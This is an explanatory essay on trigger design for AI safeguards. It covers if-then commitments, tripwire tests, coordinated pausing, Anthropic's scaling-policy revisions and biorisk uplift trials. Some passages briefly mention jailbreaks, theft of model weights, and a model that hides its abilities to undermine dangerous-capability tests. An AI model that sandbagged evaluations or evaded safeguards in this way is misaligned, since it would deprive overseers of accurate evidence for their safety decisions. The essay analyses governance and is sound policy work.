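# Forecast triggers and evidence triggers for AI safeguards: acting early versus resisting manipulation

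## What a trigger must do and when it is too late

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, sometimes decide in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A company may promise stronger security for a model once tests show that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A proposed law may require a pause in development once the estimated risk of a catastrophe passes a set level. Both contain a *trigger*, a condition set in advance that requires a specified action as soon as it is met.

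A *forecast trigger* fires when the estimated probability or date of a future event crosses a set threshold. An *evidence trigger* fires on an observed event, such as a test result or an accident. A forecast can come well before the danger, but it is a judgement that people with a stake in the answer can try to sway. Test results and accidents are harder to fake but may come too late to be useful. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on evidence triggers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes these policies as tests for dangerous capabilities, paired with commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

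### Why fix a response in advance

Improvising takes time and tends to go badly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that in a crisis nobody has planned for, companies and officials would hold the critical conversations for the first time, or hold them without knowing how the others were reasoning. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) considered what governments might need to do in a set of AI crisis scenarios, and judged that in the vast majority of cases they could not act quickly enough without preparation. The ratings cover only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the researchers themselves treat the numbers as tentative. The overall finding is not surprising, though, since somebody needs the legal power to order a shutdown, and the staff to carry it out, before a crisis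 starts.

In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company had disabled both models for every customer. The response was fast, but it affected far more people than the order covered. Its details were still open when the order came, and a prior agreement could have settled who would lose access.

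The other reason is that a company that has just paid to train a model has a strong interest in concluding that it is safe to sell. Rules are easier to agree on earlier, when nobody knows whose models they will restrict. In 2024, the newsletter Transformer made roughly this argument for if-then commitments, which are promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability. No restriction applies until the capability appears, so a sceptic who expects it never to appear gives up little by signing, apart from the cost of planning and regular testing.

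In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise caution about "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed milestones, such as professional examinations, that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute what it means when one is crossed. They would still have governments write down concrete triggers, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research, but these would require only a reassessment of plans. That is a much weaker commitment than a pause, and it leaves every *interested party* (a person or organisation that gains or loses if the trigger fires) free to argue about the response after the trigger fires, which is the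 worst time to do it.

### From forecast to incident

Forecasts tend to be the earliest signals a trigger could use, because they do not need anything dangerous to exist yet. They are also the least settled. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of a specific date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) as low in robustness, since nobody has a track record on an event that has not happened. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for a closely related milestone moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and changing how the question is framed can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. Whoever drafts the question can therefore move a forecast trigger somewhat without changing anyone's views.

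Trends come next, either in scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) or in training compute (the computing power used to train a model). Compute can be measured unusually early because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. However, it is a poor proxy for danger. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 experts, who widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. A compute limit also becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that requires exactly the limit today would need only a ninth of that compute in two years, so a dangerous model could fall below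 the limit unnoticed.

Tests for the dangerous capability itself come later. A developer can set the trigger at the capability or some way below it, and the margin is a *safety buffer*. Without a buffer, the test fires when the model already has the capability. Buffers also help people outside the company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that regulators have time to prepare for possible incidents if companies notify them when a model is approaching a threshold. The incident itself, such as a real-world attack or accident, comes last.

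Forecast and evidence triggers overlap. A compute figure is an observation, but it matters only because of a prediction about what the compute will produce. Choosing a buffer also requires guessing how quickly models will cover the remaining distance, and if progress speeds up, the same buffer gives less warning.

### The timing condition

*Lead time* is the time between a trigger firing and the danger arriving. *Response time* is the time needed to put the required action in place once the trigger has fired. A trigger can work only if

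lead time ≥ response time.

Put differently, if the danger arrives at date D and the response takes R, the trigger must fire no later than D − R.

Suppose a company needs nine months to build safeguards for its next model, and without them people could start using the model for serious harm in month 12. A trigger would have to fire by month 3 for the safeguards to be ready in time.

| Signal | Fires in | Lead time | Against the 9 months needed |
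|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | month 2 | 10 months | 1 month to spare |
| Test result | month 8 | 4 months | 5 months short |
| Incident | month 12 | none | 9 months short |

In this case, the test measured the model correctly, the company kept its promise, and the safeguards were ready in month 17. To fix the test trigger, the company could add a buffer that makes it fire five months sooner. It could also do the slow part of the work beforehand to cut the response time to four months.

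Legislation is often the slow part of a government's response. The newsletter Transformer warned in 2024 that lawmakers might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a tripwire and then took another 24 months to legislate. It returned to the point in 2026 in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected "powerful AI" within one or two years, but proposed starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once those laws had produced evidence. If legislation took 24 months, the lead time would at best equal the response time, even if lawmakers began drafting binding rules at once.

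The date on which danger arrives is also less obvious than the example suggests. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before anyone knows it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, and anyone who holds its files can copy them. Once a dangerous model exists, containing it means monitoring far more hardware, and a state may be unable to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 pathways to losing this ability and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. These are one analyst's judgements, not measurements, but they affect how lead time is calculated. Suppose that thieves copy the invented company's model in month 10, after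 which no safeguard on the company's own servers can affect the copies. The forecast of month 2 then gives eight months of lead time, which is one month too short.

Nobody knows D in advance, so even a company that relies entirely on tests has to forecast how long it will have after a test fires. A timely response can still be the wrong one. An influenza pandemic topped the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, as Mengesha and colleagues recount, yet the preparations were not designed for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they were of little use against COVID-19.

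A trigger can fire when there is no danger, which is a *false alarm*, or fire too late or not at all when there is danger, which is a *missed alarm*. The accurate test of month 8 counts as a missed alarm. Making a trigger more sensitive usually reduces missed alarms but increases false ones, and a weak signal can produce many of both. For example, a hospital tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases and also swamped doctors with false alerts, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

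*Manipulability* is how easily an interested party can make a trigger fire or stop it from firing. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Their average agreement was 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, the second highest of all 98 statements. Their own views on using compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny differed by employer. Respondents outside the private sector tended to favour this use (0.79), while those inside the sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17).

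### What should count as evidence

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and keep safety commitments. He argued that AI policy had to rest on empirical evidence and science. In the same year seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani as first author, wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. They also asked for a blueprint that maps conditions in society to policy responses, which is close to asking for a list of triggers. Much of the disagreement since has been about which signals may appear on such a list.

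*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that setting the bar for evidence too high delays action on real risks, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study the harms that are easy to measure. Unprecedented failures leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. The companies that regulation would bind also fund and write much of the research. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

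The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that most people who make the demand today are stalling. Casper and colleagues themselves call the camp diverse. They also separate rules on how developers work, such as registering models and reporting incidents, from rules on what developers may do. In their view, thin evidence is a reason to adopt the first kind soon, but it can be a legitimate argument, though not a decisive one, for postponing the second. A trigger that requires a pause is a rule of the second kind, so their paper gives more support to collecting the observations that evidence triggers depend on than to halting development on a forecast.

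*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts prediction, modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. It notes that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The example is somewhat generous to AI forecasts, because physicists could work out a bomb's effects from well-tested theory, whereas the report describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. But it does show that a policy can be based on evidence before harm occurs. The report also discusses the "evidence dilemma", in which measures that rest on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. The phrase comes from the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments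 mandated at a 2023 summit and whose latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

Acting early can burden people with safeguards against harms that never come. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a pseudonymous essay, the software engineer prof serious (2026) argues that rules against speculative harms favour established firms and get built into technical designs that are hard to undo. They can also block the experiments that would show whether the harm was real, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify them. Sarma and colleagues add that such losses are easy to overlook, since "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". But the case for acting early can also be stretched too far. If safeguards cost C and would avert a harm of size H that has probability p, they are worth having when p × H exceeds C, so anyone who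 sets H high enough can justify almost any expense, even when p is tiny.

As a remedy, prof serious proposes an observatory with the technical skill to watch how people use AI and a direct line to bodies that can intervene quickly on test results and near misses. This is an evidence trigger with a very short response time. It would satisfy the timing condition if the authorities could act that fast, which in the invented case means doing a nine-month job within four months.

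The time available to watch and learn depends on how fast AI changes the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are sceptical of forecasting but make a forecast about this themselves. They accept that advanced AI will be transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to hold back its effects. If they are right, lead times are longer than the pace of new capabilities suggests, and waiting for evidence is less risky. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more worried about AI but has some sympathy for their caution. Scientific norms, like rules of evidence in court, are slow because they guard against bias, and she fears that loosening them would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI rules. But this slowness can do serious harm. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide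 emissions in 1896, about eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. Cotra thinks that agreement on AI risk could come much faster, partly because each new model gives researchers more to study, but she does not count on it.

The case for forecast triggers thus depends on forecasts giving people more time to act. They do so only when forecasters anticipate events, and forecasters sometimes lag behind. Sarma and colleagues describe an exercise that ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and practised generalist forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The case for evidence triggers depends on evidence being harder to manipulate than forecasts, and researchers have only begun to measure how hard it is to manipulate a forecast. Developers can influence test results too. The version of Llama 4 Maverick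 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Meta had a reason to make its model look strong, but a developer that faces an expensive safeguard has a reason to make its model look weak.

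## Karnofsky's if-then commitments of 2024

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, September 2024) is the standard statement of an evidence trigger for AI. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for readers new to the idea while he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In his version, if a model has a capability that makes certain safeguards necessary, called the *tripwire capability*, and those safeguards are not ready, the developer must delay release or further development.

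The idea dates from about 2023, when Karnofsky worked on it with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described if-then commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He discloses these interests, and he argues that regulators should eventually bind AI companies more strictly than the companies would bind themselves.

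### The worked example

Karnofsky's example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person until they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

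A developer whose model has this capability may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer needs both safeguards. In 2024, users could "jailbreak" most models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get answers to requests the models normally refused. Even if a model resisted every jailbreak, a thief could use the weights to undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

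A "red team" checks the first safeguard by trying to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and approves the protections only if the attempt fails. Security is harder to certify because one weakness can undo many good practices.

### The ladder of tests

The tripwire concerns what would happen if a malicious novice used the model, and nobody can safely observe that. Karnofsky therefore describes a range of tests, from the most informative to the most practical.

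In the ideal experiment, researchers would tell determined people without expertise to make and release a real weapon. Some would have the model, others would have only search engines and textbooks, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment. A more realistic version gives participants laboratory tasks that are as hard as the steps of making a weapon but involve something harmless, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people. This version is still slow and expensive.

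Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model and advise novices over a chat service. This shows where novices get stuck and may show whether the threat is realistic, but it provides no information about any existing model. Researchers can also turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest tests, which were also the most common in 2024, ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

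Answering such questions is strictly easier than coaching a novice through the real task. A model with the tripwire capability should therefore pass the question set, and a model that fails is probably still far from the tripwire. But a pass does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may give the textbook answers and still be a poor coach. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how companies make the tests harder as newer models pass the old ones, while it remains unclear whether any of these models is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that existing tests make it plausible that AI enables amateurs to build bioweapons, but do not provide strong evidence of it.

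A failed test is also weaker evidence than it looks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or gave it too few tools. Karnofsky so wants skilled testers to spend time and money on *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's best performance. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which ranks the evidence in much the same order as Karnofsky, warns that a company could suppress its model's score on a test for a dangerous capability while the capability itself kept growing, which is another reason to trust a low score from a company's own testers less than a high one.

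SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that a sufficiently large laboratory study costs millions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since run such a study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

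Results on computer-based tests were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A trigger based on such tests would be much more likely to fire than one based on the laboratory trial.

AI may still have helped. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The trial was also slow, with nearly eight months between the first session in June 2025 and publication in February 2026. A company that waited for such a result before starting work on safeguards would have to add those months to its response time.

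### The buffer, and who can agree on it

The practical tests can only suggest that a model is getting close to the capability in the "if" part, so Karnofsky would leave a safety buffer and have the "then" part take effect at that point, with a test result still as the trigger.

Company predictions serve only as a planning aid. A developer that expects to reach the tripwire in N years can work backwards to decide how many security staff it needs by then. The obligation does not change if the prediction is wrong, so a developer whose model reaches the tripwire early still has to wait until its safeguards are ready. Influencing the prediction could leave the company unprepared but could not release it from its commitment. Forecasts had a larger role in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which, according to Karnofsky's notes, required tighter security if a model reached "high" risk or if the company forecast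 that it would.

The planning seems to have some effect. In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Painter (2025) reports that companies with such policies put more staff and attention into security than he thinks they otherwise would. Managers realise that unfinished safeguards could delay their next model.

Karnofsky's main argument for if-then commitments is political. In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development at once, but he knew they did not. Some people find the risks far-fetched, some expect safety research to keep up, and others care more about the United States staying ahead. He hoped all of them could support a pause under stated conditions. Sceptics would give up little by agreeing, and strong safeguards would come soon if the worried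 people were right. Painter likewise values these policies because they let people avoid arguing about how fast AI will progress.

The argument comes back when they have to choose the size of the buffer. Suppose that safeguards take nine months to build, as in the earlier invented case, and that the developer measures its buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), as Anthropic's first policy did. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the safeguards take R years, then

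buffer ≥ gᴿ.

With R = 0.75, someone who expects fourfold growth each year needs a buffer of about 2.8, so the trigger must fire when a model has 1/2.8 of the effective compute at which the danger appears. Someone who expects sixteenfold growth needs a buffer of 8. Both have agreed to the same if-then commitment, but the second wants safeguards to start at about a third of the effective compute the first would choose, because their forecasts differ.

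This weakens the political argument but doesn't refute it. A dispute about whether a buffer should be 3 or 8 is probably easier to settle than one about halting AI development today, and each new model gives both sides more data on growth. However, the forecast is now part of a technical number that few outsiders will examine, and a developer that wants to delay an expensive safeguard can argue for a small buffer. Karnofsky concedes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent.

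### The December sketch

Karnofsky returned to the weakness of easy tests in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, which Carnegie published in December 2024. Once models pass these tests, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. He therefore paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but developers would have no practical way to find out. They should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act. This would stop companies from responding to every passed test with a harder one.

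| Candidate tripwire | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert to a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt equally difficult but safe laboratory tasks |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons programme to the standard of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
| Raising a mid-level state's cyber operations to the standard of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists attack partners who have agreed to it |
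| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Researchers who look for flaws use the model, and testers measure their pace |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for a given effect | Experts design an AI campaign and compare it with traditional methods in an experiment |
| Automating AI research or greatly speeding it up | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

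The sketch also gives criteria for choosing a tripwire. The capability must have a plausible way to cause very large harm, meaning a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards must be hard to build, since a developer can adopt easy ones straight away. The description of the capability must be precise enough to guide a limit eval. The capability should also be one that might emerge relatively soon, so the choice of what to test for depends partly on a forecast. Karnofsky presents the list as a starting point and thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

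Two months later, Painter said it had become difficult to show that a model lacked a capability. METR had designed AI research tasks to take human experts eight hours, and models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He suggested that some future triggers might have to rely on incident reports or on how heavily companies use AI in their own research.

### Thresholds that nobody kept

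*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online essay, imagines the if-then commitments people would have written in 2020. One plausible commitment was to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since met or nearly met all the conditions it imagines, and that companies should behave as if they had made these commitments. It says they should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. The essay counts near misses because it holds that a model needs only to look potentially dangerous to trigger a commitment.

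No company had made these promises, so none broke them. But the objection suggests that a capability can look alarming in advance and ordinary once it arrives. This fits the observation by Sarma and colleagues that AI passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy.

The best reply uses Karnofsky's criteria from December. A behaviour that would have shocked people in 2020 is not a good tripwire unless it could plausibly lead to enormous damage, and a fairly weak model that deceives someone in an experiment may pose no such threat. On this view, the imagined thresholds were badly chosen, and dropping them is a sign of learning. The reply works less well for deception than for most milestones, because a model that hides its abilities can undermine the tests that other triggers depend on. Companies could also use the reply as an easy excuse to drop inconvenient thresholds.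 That would be harder if they published, with each tripwire, the steps by which they expect the capability to cause harm, because a company that later dropped the tripwire would have to say which step was wrong.

### Competitors

An if-then commitment binds only the company that makes it. A year before Karnofsky's paper, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that several companies should pause work when a test finds a dangerous capability in one company's model. That company would pause work on the model and similar ones, and the other developers, once notified, would pause work on their own similar models. All of them would also stop publishing related research. They would resume only after analysing the capability, adding safeguards and reaching a set safety threshold.

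A rival's failed test gives the other companies an early warning. If their models are six months behind, they learn of the danger about six months before their own tests would have revealed it.

Alaga and Schuett consider four arrangements: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. They find the shared auditor particularly promising because it balances what would be good for society with what companies might accept, though they think the law should eventually require pauses. A contract among competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law in the United States and the European Union. Passing the warning through an auditor may reduce that risk.

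A test that can stop a whole industry is also a more attractive target for manipulation. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, that a lagging developer might want a pause to catch up, and that any developer might train its models to pass the tests. They recommend transparent testing and whistleblower channels to guard against dishonestly triggered pauses, and secret test questions to guard against training to the test. These remedies conflict to some extent, since a test that outsiders can inspect is also easier to train for. The scheme does not specify how dangerous a capability must be or which models count as similar, and these two choices together determine how often everyone has to stop.

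Karnofsky offers companies an *escape clause*, which lets them stop keeping a commitment if someone who does not follow the same rules is close to building a more capable model. Otherwise, careful companies might fall behind, and a less careful one might build the dangerous model anyway. He quotes fuller wording from METR that requires a company to first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. If it then continues development, it must work with governments on limits for all developers, itself included, and state openly that its development is no longer safe.

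The clause is in effect a forecast trigger that switches safeguards off. It depends on how close a rival is to a better model, and the company judging this gains from concluding that the rival is close. METR's wording discourages abuse, because few companies would want to tell the public that their work is unsafe. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that the situation was not imminent, since a few developers interested in if-then commitments seemed likely to build the next generation of leading models. By February 2025, after the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Painter thought it quite likely that companies would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else was doing so. He wanted them to admit it if they did, and hoped that several companies saying they could no longer manage the risk alone would give governments a problem they know how to solve.

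## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and has the longest record of any if-then policy for AI. The company has revised it eight times. In May 2025 one of its triggers fired, and Anthropic put the promised safeguards in place. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it ever had to pause.

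The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). More capable models required a higher level, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the next level in place in time.

### Testing intervals and the sixfold buffer

A test trigger can fire only when somebody runs the test. The first policy required tests every three months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It also set a safety buffer of six times in effective compute, so a test was supposed to fire at no more than a sixth of the level at which the dangerous capability would appear. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this buffer gives a lead time of

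ln 6 / ln g years,

which is between 15 and 16 months for fourfold growth and about 8 months for sixteenfold growth.

Within a year, Anthropic was struggling to apply these rules. Its public log of changes to the policy lists the ways it had fallen short by October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer, because staff could not use its methods to confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold. They had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

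Version 2, issued that month, dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and instead required testers to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities and its performance on the same tasks. It required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, such as better tools. Anthropic explained that the earlier three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

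This was probably a fair response to the state of the science, but it made the trigger easier to influence. An outside expert can, at least in principle, check whether a test fires at a sixth of some level. Showing that an informal estimate is too optimistic is much harder until the next model arrives. The interval between tests also matters, because a model can cross the warning level just after a test. With a sixfold buffer and a test after every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly missed the warning level could grow almost fourfold before the next test. The remaining buffer would then be a factor of about 1.5, or three and a half months at fourfold annual growth.

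Version 2 also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, where previously specified tests had decided the matter. Uncertainty therefore counted against the model. The same revision weakened the trigger for a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently. That ability had automatically required stronger safeguards, but now it led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the levels it first considered did not justify ASL-3.

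### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Under the new burden of proof, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, even though it had not shown that Opus 4 could give such help.

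The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers that checked both users' requests and the model's answers. Trusted users, such as some biologists, could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and tightened its security. One new measure limited how quickly data could leave its systems, so that stealing a model's weights would take longer.

Anthropic had published an outline of these protections in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The outline covered access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past conversations and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. An evidence trigger with little lead time can still work when, as here, much of the preparation happens before the trigger is met.

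Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. The classifiers needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment helped settle arguments. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is more doubtful about the policy's effect on security. The focus on protecting weights may have drawn attention away from ordinary improvements, and staff disagreed about what the standard required.

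On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that a malicious novice was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can change the safeguards an if-then commitment requires, as well as the trigger for them. Activating safeguards on time does less good if the company has just made the requirements easier to meet.

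### Nine months without an answer

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that, more than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised controlled trial whose results he called forthcoming. He did not name the trial, but it was probably the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, which had appeared six days earlier. That study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, and its models included the Opus 4 series.

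The trial had found no clear benefit from using AI to complete the core tasks, but its design was demanding for participants. Most were undergraduates, and they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no laboratory instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

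AI seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

These results do not show that Opus 4 was safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

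The trial also allows a rare comparison between a forecast and an observation. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the observed rate was slightly lower with AI. A forecast trigger set at a doubling of the success rate would have fired, and the trial would not have confirmed the forecast. In this case, the company's precautionary rule also indicated danger, but the most realistic test showed no clear sign of it.

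*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that people using AI had a large advantage on the computer-based tests, with one exception. On a long virology exercise in which both groups received the key scientific paper, the AI group scored 0.534 and the group without AI scored 0.582. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature. Some of AI's advantage on the other tests may therefore come from finding information, which is only part of making a weapon.

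Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the period when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince other people that it is high. For biological weapons, this period began in May 2025 and had not ended by February 2026.

Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to think a single line could serve both purposes. A trigger at L is early enough to prevent a company from imposing much risk, but rivals and governments may see no reason to join in. By H they might be willing to act, but the danger may already have arrived. Under early policies, a company that invoked an escape clause was supposed to raise the alarm, which depended on H coming soon enough. Karnofsky now expects that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

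His argument applies much more strongly to a pause than to the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could accept the drawbacks of adding classifiers on weak evidence, and it did. The length of the grey zone also depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator required developers to show that their models were safe, as medicines agencies do with drugs, it could act at L without waiting for H. Karnofsky would support such a system but sees too little political will for it. The grey zone is therefore mainly a problem for voluntary commitments and for governments that want proof of danger before they act.

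### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and bore the consequences. It could therefore influence the outcome without falsifying anything, however hard a test result is to fake.

Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed would cost a company K. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that outsiders will find out, which would cost it F. A company that considered only its own interests would stay silent whenever

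K > q × F.

K was moderate for the ASL-3 safeguards but enormous for the next thresholds, which covered AI that helps states and other capable groups with weapons and AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Karnofsky believed crossing either threshold would require Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers. In early 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing or doing something equally drastic.

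He reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account deserves weight because it is an admission against his employer's interest, but he also used it to argue for removing the pause commitment, a change his employer wanted.

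Anthropic's treatment of AI research shows how much its policy left to judgement. An intermediate threshold, AI R&D-4, covered a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had faced a similar difficulty over biological weapons in May 2025 and had responded by activating the safeguards.

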